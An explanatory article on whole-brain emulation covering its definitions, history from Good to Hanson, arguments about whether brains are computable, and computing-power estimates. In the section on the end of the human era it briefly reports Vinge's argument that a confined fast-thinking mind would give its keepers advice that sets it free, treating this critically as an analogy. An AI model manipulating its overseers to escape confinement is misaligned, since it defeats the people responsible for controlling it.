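# Modelling the human brain in a computer: whole-brain emulation as a route to superhuman intelligence

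## What brain emulation is and how it came to be linked with the end of the human era

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run it on a computer. The model would behave as the brain did, for the same reasons. In science fiction and much popular writing, this is called "uploading". Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it. The idea has been more influential than that number would suggest, because it seems to offer a way to build machines as capable as people without first understanding how thinking works.

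The argument that leads from scanning a brain to the end of human predominance has five steps:

1. The brain is a physical organ. Thought, memory and decision depend on what its cells do, and the cells obey ordinary physics and chemistry.
2. A computer can calculate what the brain does. Given the present state of the parts and the signals coming in, a program could work out the next state closely enough for the same kind of behaviour to follow.
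3. People could scan a particular brain and turn the scan into such a program. They would need to know how the parts work and connect, but not why that arrangement produces intelligence.
4. Software has freedoms that an organ lacks. Its operators could run the model faster, copy it and alter it.
5. Intelligence beyond the human would result, and people would stop being the agents who decide what happens on Earth.

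These steps call for different kinds of evidence. Whether a computer can reproduce a brain's activity is partly a philosophical question. Scanning and modelling are engineering problems, and progress on them can be measured. Any program can be sped up and copied with little extra work, but altering an emulation in useful ways may be harder. The claim that people would be displaced is as much about economics and power as about brains, and it could be false even if someone built a perfect emulation.

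### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell. Most neurons have branches, called dendrites, that collect signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The signal is usually a spike, a brief electrical pulse. An axon meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse, where an arriving spike typically releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Such changes in synapses and neurons are called plasticity, and they allow a brain to learn and remember. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently in a hungry animal and a fed one.

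A connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses. It leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how strongly each connection acts. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. Researchers have finished connectomes for the worm and the fly. A human has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly.

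### Simulation and emulation

The standard definitions come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results by any internal means, while an emulation reproduces them by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by imitating the other's processor and memory. The emulator ignores the electrical behaviour of the original's components, because that behaviour affects the programs only through the stored bits. Whole-brain emulation depends on the assumption, among others, that brains also have a level below which detail stops mattering.

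Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x(t) that changes with inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). It produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes a model that produces the right outputs only because someone chose G cleverly.

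No model of a brain could meet this standard exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in their starting state leads to very different behaviour later. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then behave in a way the original brain could have, though not exactly as it did.

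Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would draw on the stored memory or report that there was none. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because a faithful emulation would also reproduce the diarist's false memories. Still, a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

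Recording more of what a person senses and does would not obviously make it possible to emulate their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a record of everything a person senses and does in a lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits. A human brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among some 10^22 possible connections between pairs of neurons. If the wiring were arbitrary, just specifying which connections exist would take nearly 30 bits per synapse, in total more than ten times the lifetime record. Real wiring has regularities that would reduce this figure, so the comparison is an illustration, not a proof, but it explains why proposals for emulation start from brain tissue rather than a person's behaviour.

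A model can count as an emulation and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues use "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must contain to count as an emulation, and treat its accuracy separately. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The 2008 roadmap had set out a longer series of targets, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

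| Level | Name | What the builders must achieve | What would mark success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions | Structure, chemistry and dynamics are accurate at that scale |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | The scan holds enough information to get from structure to function |
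| 2 | Brain database | A combination of scan and parts list that covers the brain's low-level objects | Each object in the scan matches one object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness | The small-scale causal dynamics are of the right general kind |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | The model adapts over the long term and responds appropriately |
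| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of the scanned brain than to that of any other | Most of the individual's memories and skills are present |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job | In the limiting case, acquaintances cannot tell the model's answers from the person's |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had | The model is conscious as a normal human is |
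| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | The person would be rational to care about the model's future as their own |

The roadmap deals mainly with levels 1 to 5 and describes their relation to the last three as not obvious. Level 6a is an odd fit at the top, because a good enough simulation might fill a job without reproducing any brain. Level 4 matters most for the five-step argument, which needs a model with the full human range of behaviour and learning that can be sped up and copied, but doesn't need the model to be conscious or to be a particular person.

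### From Bernal to the Oxford workshop

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of moving a mind out of its original tissue to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without any break in consciousness. The prediction that machines would overtake people had a separate origin. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM lecture by the British statistician I. J. Good, describes a machine good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science over to machines. Good thought the result could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter.

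The better-known statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good was answering, among others, B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless when there was an easier, traditional way to make human brains. Good conceded that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought that doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.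 He gave no calculation to support this estimate. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

In his 1965 paper, Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million, which he called a "millikeynes", a thousandth of the economist J. M. Keynes's estimated value to the world. He expected instead a very large artificial neural network, designed partly by analogy with the brain and taught somewhat as a child is. Today this would count as brain-like AI rather than brain emulation, because it would not copy any particular person's brain.

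The idea of scanning and copying an individual came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), a robot surgeon studies a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient, writes a program that models the clump, and wires the program in beside it. The patient holds a button that switches between the tissue and the model. When pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump, until the whole mind is running in a computer. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from the 1988 book *Mind Children*, retells the operation with the surgeon working down through the brain layer by layer. In both versions, the patient then turns a control marked "speed" and thinks a thousand times faster. Copies and alterations follow. In the later text, the patient slows the onset of boredom, because a mind with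 hours to spend on every trivial event would otherwise be useless, and then enlarges short-term memory to hold the longer trains of thought.

This is nearly the present form of the argument's fourth step, but Moravec expected ordinary robots, rather than emulation, to displace humanity. "We will simply be outclassed", he wrote in 1978, and he proposed the operation for people who did not want to be left behind. Sandberg and Bostrom later judged gradual replacement an unlikely first method, because the equipment would have to scan living, changing tissue and connect with it seamlessly at the same time. The first careful technical study, a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle, covered electron microscopes and automated image analysis rather than surgery.

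The phrase "the human era" comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He lists four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Emulation is not on the list. A running brain model could fall under the first route, but Vinge does not place it there, and he cites *Mind Children* only for trends in computer hardware.

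Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, from "strong superhumanity", which goes beyond speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. An emulation of a human brain is weakly superhuman as soon as it runs faster than the original. Making it strongly superhuman would require alterations, and having a faithful copy of a brain would not directly teach its makers what to alter.

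*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) made emulation itself the turning point. Robin Hanson, later an economist, supposed that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone could write software as intelligent as a human. By then, neuroscientists might understand how small units such as synapses and cells behave, but not the brain's larger organisation. He argued that this would be enough to emulate a brain, just as programmers can "port" software to a new machine without understanding it, if they understand the language it is written in. The resulting minds, or uploads, would need no childhood or training, so their number could grow as fast as factories could make hardware. Hanson foresaw economic consequences, including falling wages, and a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads. This scenario depends on the number and speed of uploads, and does not require any of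 them to be cleverer than the cleverest human.

On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on whether whole-brain emulation was feasible. Hanson and Merkle attended, along with specialists in neuroscience and brain scanning. The organisers set aside social consequences and the philosophy of mind and identity, and the roadmap that followed in 2008 keeps largely to scanning, interpretation and modelling. It adopts a rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its unproven assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the doubt. The roadmap uses this rule to make its claims about the engineering steps testable, but does not apply it to the prediction that emulation would end the human era.

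### Three meanings of the end of the human era

In the mildest sense, humans go on living much as they are, but other minds surpass them, do the important thinking and make the important decisions. Good's worry that the human race might become "redundant" is of this kind. The five steps, if they hold, lead only to this outcome, and even then humans could be surpassed without losing control, which is what Good's docile machine was meant to ensure. Vinge thought humans would lose control. He argued that a confined mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that happened to set it free. He also argued that competition would defeat any ban, because the advantages were so large that a law would only ensure that someone else built such a mind first. The confinement argument is an analogy with a human prisoner, and the other is a forecast about governments,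 for which he gave no example of a ban that had been tried.

A second meaning is that humans are transformed and their successors are people in a new form. Vinge wrote that the best one could ask for was "that humans themselves would become their own successors". Moravec described this future both as replacement and as continuation. *Mind Children*, as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved by Elon University, he said that robots would continue humanity, and would no more be its extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of their parents. Some people still hope for this. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, by one guest's paraphrase, the host rejoiced that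 his generation was the last that would need to think about having children biologically.

The third meaning is extinction, which Vinge considered possible but not inevitable. It requires a further premise, for instance that the new minds want the resources people live on, or that nobody with power cares to keep people alive. Emulation could also lead to extinction without any hostility. The operation Moravec described leaves the patient's body dead, and if everyone chose it, no biological humans would remain. Whether humanity would then have been transformed or become extinct depends on whether the model is a continuation of the original person, which is level 6c in the roadmap's table.

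## Judging whether a brain can be computed at all

Scanning a brain would achieve little if no program could do what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom listed seven main assumptions that must hold for emulation to work. The level numbers below come from the roadmap's success criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom tied only some of the assumptions to particular levels, and the other entries in the third column follow from what each level requires.

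| Assumption | Claim | Levels that need it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | The physical facts settle all the others, mental ones included | Strictly, none up to 6a | Neurons spike in ways that no physical cause can account for |
| Computability | A computer could calculate brain activity, or at least all of it that affects behaviour | 3 and above | A human ability that no computation could produce |
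| Scale separation | Below some level, detail can be summarised without loss | 3 and above | Finer detail keeps changing behaviour at every level, in ways no summary captures |
| Non-organicism | Builders need to understand the parts and their interactions, not the whole | 3 and above | An accurate model of all the parts still fails to act like a brain |
| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts well enough to model them | All except 1b | A part stays unpredictable, beyond its noise, after full measurement |
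| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could really build can run the model | 3 and above | The coarsest adequate model needs more computing than any such machine offers |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, not all of it | 4 and above | A good brain model misbehaves until the whole body is modelled in detail |

A failed emulation alone would not show which assumption was false, because a poor scan or a programming error could cause a similar failure. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from narrower tests and from argument.

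### Physicalism

Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism a convenient but not necessary assumption for brain emulation. If consciousness were non-physical and accompanied brain activity without altering it, a model that reproduced the activity would still produce the right speech and movement, whether or not it was conscious.

The stronger form of dualism, associated with Descartes, would be a problem for emulation because it holds that a non-physical mind acts on the brain and changes what it does. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treats this as perhaps the most important remaining reason to doubt that people could emulate a brain. He has some sympathy with dualism but finds little evidence for this form of it. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees not much reason to think a program couldn't reproduce its role, though he does not regard the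 matter as settled. To settle it against emulation, physiologists would have to find neurons whose spiking differs from what their inputs and ion currents allow by more than noise can explain.

### Computability and Gödel's theorem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules, one step at a time, with unlimited memory. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the conjecture that such a machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If the thesis is true, and a brain turns its present state and inputs into a next state and outputs, then some program could do the same. The thesis sets no limit on how long that program would take.

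The best-known argument that a brain cannot be computed comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with a moderate amount of arithmetic is incomplete. For any such system F, he constructed an arithmetical sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G(F), F would be inconsistent, so a consistent F does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

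The philosopher J. R. Lucas wrote in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem seemed to him to prove that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system, so there is a sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that it cannot produce but a person can see is true. Adding that sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

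But G(F) is true only if F is consistent. Ordinary arithmetic proves that F is consistent if and only if G(F) holds, as the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. The machine can therefore reach the same conditional conclusion as the person. The person does better only by knowing that F is consistent, and nobody knows this of a system rich enough to represent a human mind. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that such a system might also be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. That may be true of contradictions people notice, but others could remain unnoticed.

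The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives the new version in steps, which run roughly as follows for a mathematician reasoning about herself:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures her powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it yields only truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F.
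3. She therefore knows that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But she is F′, so F′ can establish whatever she can.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), found this argument more interesting than Penrose's other argument from Gödel, which most critics had concentrated on. He thought step 2 was the weak one, and argued that claiming to know that one is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction in step 6 is no evidence against the supposition in step 1. Mathematicians' record also counts against step 2. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, which had a flaw that nobody found until 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only "unassailable"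 truths matter. McDermott found that category too vague to support the argument.

Even Feferman, who thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, found that Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. He also listed technical errors in the book, though he did not think they alone undermined its conclusion. Gödel had drawn a weaker conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable.

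The argument also fails to apply to emulation for a simpler reason. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. An emulation of a mathematician would make her mistakes as well as her discoveries, so its assertions need not all be consistent with one another.

### Quantum effects in neurons

Penrose inferred that if understanding is uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable too. He looked for it in quantum mechanics, where a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. He proposed that a superposition collapses into one state on its own when the alternatives differ enough in their effect on the geometry of space-time. The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* treats their proposal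 as completely separate from the argument about Gödel's theorem, and the two do need different replies.

A conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, so quantum computation in the brain would not in itself make the brain uncomputable. But the memory needed can double with each added quantum bit. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of microtubules in a brain at about 10^16. If each held one quantum bit in a single linked system, a conventional simulation would need 2 to the power of 10^16 bits, which no physical machine could supply. Quantum computation could therefore make the brain impractical to simulate, but only Penrose's further claim, that the collapse of the quantum state follows no computable rule, calls into question whether the brain is computable even in principle.

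The main physical objection is decoherence, the destruction of a superposition by contact with its surroundings. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast it would happen. A neuron that was both firing and resting would have about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once. A single collision with another particle would fix an ion on one side or the other. The superposition would therefore last about 1/(NΛ), where N is the number of ions and Λ is each ion's collision rate, which comes to some 10^-20 seconds. For an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he found 10^-13 seconds. Brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so both superpositions would vanish long before they could affect them. Tegmark added that a better-protected quantum process elsewhere would decohere as soon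 as it exchanged information with neurons.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, conceded that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but said that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition inside microtubules. In their theory, the superposed states differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, not the width of a tube. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superpositions would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. That is at least a hundred million times longer than Tegmark's figure, but shorter than a spike, which lasts about a millisecond. They reached 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds only by assuming that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the tubes. They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives the wrong dependence on temperature, but *Quantum Models of Mind* reports a mistake about temperature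 in their criticism.

More recent work has not closed the gap. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025) favours quantum computation in microtubules, but its model gives coherence of only about 10^-6 seconds. The paper proposes spectroscopic experiments to look for this coherence. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments have refuted Lajos Diósi's rival theory of collapse, which predicts that collapsing systems give off radiation. Penrose's version predicts no radiation and remains open. The paper also describes experiments in which energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, farther than classical models predict. This is evidence about how proteins transfer energy, and Gassab and colleagues acknowledge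 that nobody understands how such effects would reach the scale of brain function.

Tegmark's figures do not rule out every quantum theory of mind. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to his paper under the same title, presents a theory in which a person's thoughts influence the brain through effects that decoherence leaves intact. Such a theory needs direct evidence that thoughts have this influence.

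Finding long-lived coherence in living neurons would not by itself refute computability. Experimenters would also have to show that the coherence changes spiking, and that the changes follow no computable rule. The last point may be impossible to establish from behaviour alone, because a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime and, as the philosopher David Boyer noted in reply to Lucas, a machine could be programmed to reproduce any finite output. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that persistent failures of emulation with no other good explanation would be some evidence against computability.

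### Continuous signals, noise and chaos

Voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, but a digital computer stores numbers to limited precision. In theory, a system that used infinitely precise quantities could compute things that a Turing machine cannot. Brains are too noisy for this, because heat and unreliable synapses blur their signals. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a signal stored in M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or six decibels per bit. Electrodes in brain tissue commonly record fluctuations of millivolts against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Seven bits would match that precision, and computers routinely use 32 or 64 bits per number.

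Rounding errors would still grow, because brains are probably chaotic. A small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which nearby states diverge. Making the initial state a thousand times more precise delays the divergence by only ln(1000)/λ, so no achievable precision would keep an emulation's states close to the original brain's for long.

But the original brain could not repeat its own sequence of states either. If it started twice from the same state with the same inputs, random events at its synapses would soon make the two runs diverge. A particular brain is characterised by the range of sequences it might follow and how likely each one is. The roadmap therefore sets a looser standard, under which a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The errors should also be unbiased, since small errors that always go in the same direction can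 add up to a change of character.

People survive much larger disturbances to brain activity than rounding errors. Sandberg and Bostrom cite victims of near-drowning in cold water whose brain activity stopped for a time and who recovered as themselves. The preservation of memory and personality therefore cannot depend on the exact course of activity at a given moment. A program can supply the brain's noise from a random number generator. This would fail only if the apparent noise contained a hidden signal that the brain uses, and there is no evidence of one.

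### Scale separation

Emulating a brain is feasible only if, at some level between atoms and the whole organ, its behaviour can be predicted without simulating everything smaller. Physicists can predict how a laser's beam builds up and decays from a few large-scale quantities, without tracking how each of its enormous number of atoms interacts with light, because the fast events among the atoms affect the beam only through their combined result. A turbulent fluid has no such separation between scales. Swirls of all sizes act on one another, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale too.

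Houweling and Brecht (2008) found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. This finding, which Sandberg and Bostrom raise against their own assumption, seems to suggest turbulence. It is good evidence against models that represent groups of neurons only by their average activity, because the average could hide the one neuron that tipped the decision. It does not show that events inside neurons prevent modelling, because the experimenters stimulated a neuron, and a neuron-by-neuron model includes that kind of event.

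Even a few molecules can determine whether a synapse changes. Scale separation allows for this, provided a model can replace the molecules with something simpler, such as a concentration or a probability of release, without changing the pattern of what follows. Sandberg and Bostrom think a workable separation might lie at the synapse, or between single molecules and their concentrations. The assumption would fail if simplifying at any level altered behaviour. The brain could still be computable in that case, but the simulation would be too large to run.

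### Dreyfus and the need for understanding

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. He held that human intelligence does not work by applying formal rules to symbols. A skilled driver, for example, can brake in time without consulting a rule about distances. This was a serious objection to programmers who hoped to write down human knowledge as a list of facts and instructions.

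The rules in an emulation would describe how ions cross a membrane or how a synapse strengthens, not how to drive. A program can predict the path of a falling stone using equations, although the stone follows no instructions. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted the brain may be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as artificial neural networks do. If so, modelling that mechanism would reproduce a skill such as driving, even if nobody could state the skill as rules.

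The same reasoning supports non-organicism. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic activity that may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if its builders don't know what the rhythms do.

This argument works only if the builders include the right properties, and they may need some theory of brain function to know which those are. A property left out by mistake might have no visible effect until the model had to learn something or fall asleep. Sandberg and Bostrom concede the point, and expect builders to need broad knowledge of low-level processes and enough knowledge of higher-level ones to test the result, but much less than a full explanation of intelligence.

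### Tractable parts and tractable models

Component tractability is hard to judge because nobody has a complete list of the components. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, biologists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and were still finding more. As of 2003, about 150 to 200 receptors in human cells had no known matching chemical. Sandberg and Bostrom expected most of the missing substances to resemble known ones and to add quantities to a model without changing its structure. But they allowed for surprises, such as the then-recent finding that a roundworm uses protons (hydrogen nuclei) as a signal.

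Less detailed models of the brain are easier to simulate. Physicists understand the mechanics of atoms well, but a model made of atoms would need a vast computer. A model made of brain regions would need little computing power, but nobody can yet say exactly what each region computes. Emulation therefore needs a single level of detail at which three assumptions all hold: finer events can be summarised, scientists understand the parts, and a practical computer can run the whole model.

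### How much of the body to include

Brains depend on bodies for more than movement. Neurons in the spinal cord learn, and its circuits for standing and stepping are flexible. Hormones, nutrients and possibly immune signals also change how the brain works. A model that left all this out might behave badly even if it simulated the brain accurately.

The additions look small beside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the spinal cord has 13.5 million neurons, about one for every ten thousand in the brain, so scanning and modelling it too would add little work. A standard cord might even be enough, although the emulation could then spend months learning to control its body, as a patient in rehabilitation does. The body's chemistry involves some 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer. Protein interactions would be harder to model, because there are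 perhaps 650,000 of them. Brain-centredness would be in serious doubt if accurate behaviour depended on that level of detail throughout the body.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers used the possibility of emulation to argue that human-level machine intelligence is coming, whether or not it comes by that route. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
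2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He defines a "machine" as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, "AI" as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "before long" as within centuries. He measures intelligence by behaviour, which sets aside whether the emulation would be conscious. Going from human-level to superhuman AI requires a further argument with its own premises.

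A blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers speak, objected that if anything could count as a defeater, his conclusion amounted to saying that X is true unless something makes it false. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers defined defeaters more narrowly, as whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. This definition answers the charge of triviality, but he admits that a shortage of resources is hard to classify, because it might prevent people from using a capacity or mean that they never had it.

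That ambiguity matters most for the second premise. Chalmers supports it by saying that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and by pointing to the general progress of science. The first argument shows at most that a suitable program could exist, not that people will be able to write it, get the data for it or run it.

The more modest conclusion is that if the brain is a machine and its activity is computable, then some possible program behaves with human-level intelligence. This would be true even if nobody ever built an emulation, so researchers who build AI from scratch can rely on it too, although it gives them no way to find such a program or to estimate how long the search will take. Penrose's objection also has less force here, because, as Chalmers observes, if brains do use an uncomputable quantum process, engineers might build artificial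 devices that use it too.

This conclusion doesn't require scale separation or a tractable simulation, because an imaginary computer of unlimited size could track every particle in a brain and body. Real builders have no such computer, and they couldn't fully specify the starting state of a particular person's brain at that level, because quantum mechanics limits what any scan can measure. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this limit, rather than computing power, might be the main obstacle to a simulation at the quantum level.

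## Choosing how much detail to copy and finding the computing power

The builders of an emulation have to leave out some of the brain's detail, and their choice of what to omit largely determines how big a computer they need. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) for a coarse model to 10^43 for one that tracks individual molecules. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, runs at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million.

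### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale from John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop. Its numbered levels describe what goes into a model and don't correspond to the success levels in the roadmap's other list, which describe how well the result behaves. The last two columns give the requirements for emulating a human brain in real time, meaning that one second of brain activity takes one second to compute.

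| Level of detail | Name | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Computing power (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it, as in early AI programs | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | About 100,000 regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
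| 4 | Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10^19 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion channels and currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^7 | 10^26 |
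| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins join together | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random motion of every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

Models further down the table require less understanding but more computation, and they need different data. A model made of computational modules would need a small amount of data that is very hard to get, such as the content of someone's memories. A model made of molecules would need the type, position and velocity of about 10^25 molecules, at 31 bytes each.

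In an informal poll at the workshop on how much detail an emulation would need, most answers fell between spiking networks (level 4) and the metabolome (level 6). Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need protein complexes (level 8 or 9), but that later ones could work with much less detail. Fiala argued that capturing the differences between individual brains would require at least a spiking network, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and proteins would probably require the metabolome or something finer.

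The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap thanks only thirteen workshop participants by name, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are likely to find it more plausible than most neuroscientists do. Still, the range of detail they chose matters because simulating the metabolome takes a million times as much computing power as simulating a spiking network. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study that expected current chip technology to reach its limit between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s, with heat as the main obstacle. A spiking network would need computing power within that range, while the metabolome would need ten thousand times the upper limit.

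The metabolome figure is probably too high. It assumes that the computer recalculates every chemical concentration 10,000 times a second, but many concentrations change far more slowly. At ten updates a second, the total would fall from 10^25 to 10^22. Fast reactions at synapses would still need more frequent updates, so the real figure depends on how much of the chemistry is slow.

The first emulation may need more computing power than any later one, because its builders would not yet know which details they could safely leave out. The obvious way to find out is to start with too many details and remove them one at a time.

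### From neurons and synapses to operations per second

A rough estimate for a spiking network multiplies four numbers:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update

A point neuron is a simplified model that adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold. For a brain made of these, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, 1,000 updates a second and 10 operations per update. The product is 10^19 FLOP/s, though they print 10^18, apparently by mistake. The update rate is high because whether a synapse grows stronger or weaker can depend on the order of two spikes less than five milliseconds apart, and a model that updated much less often would sometimes get the order wrong.

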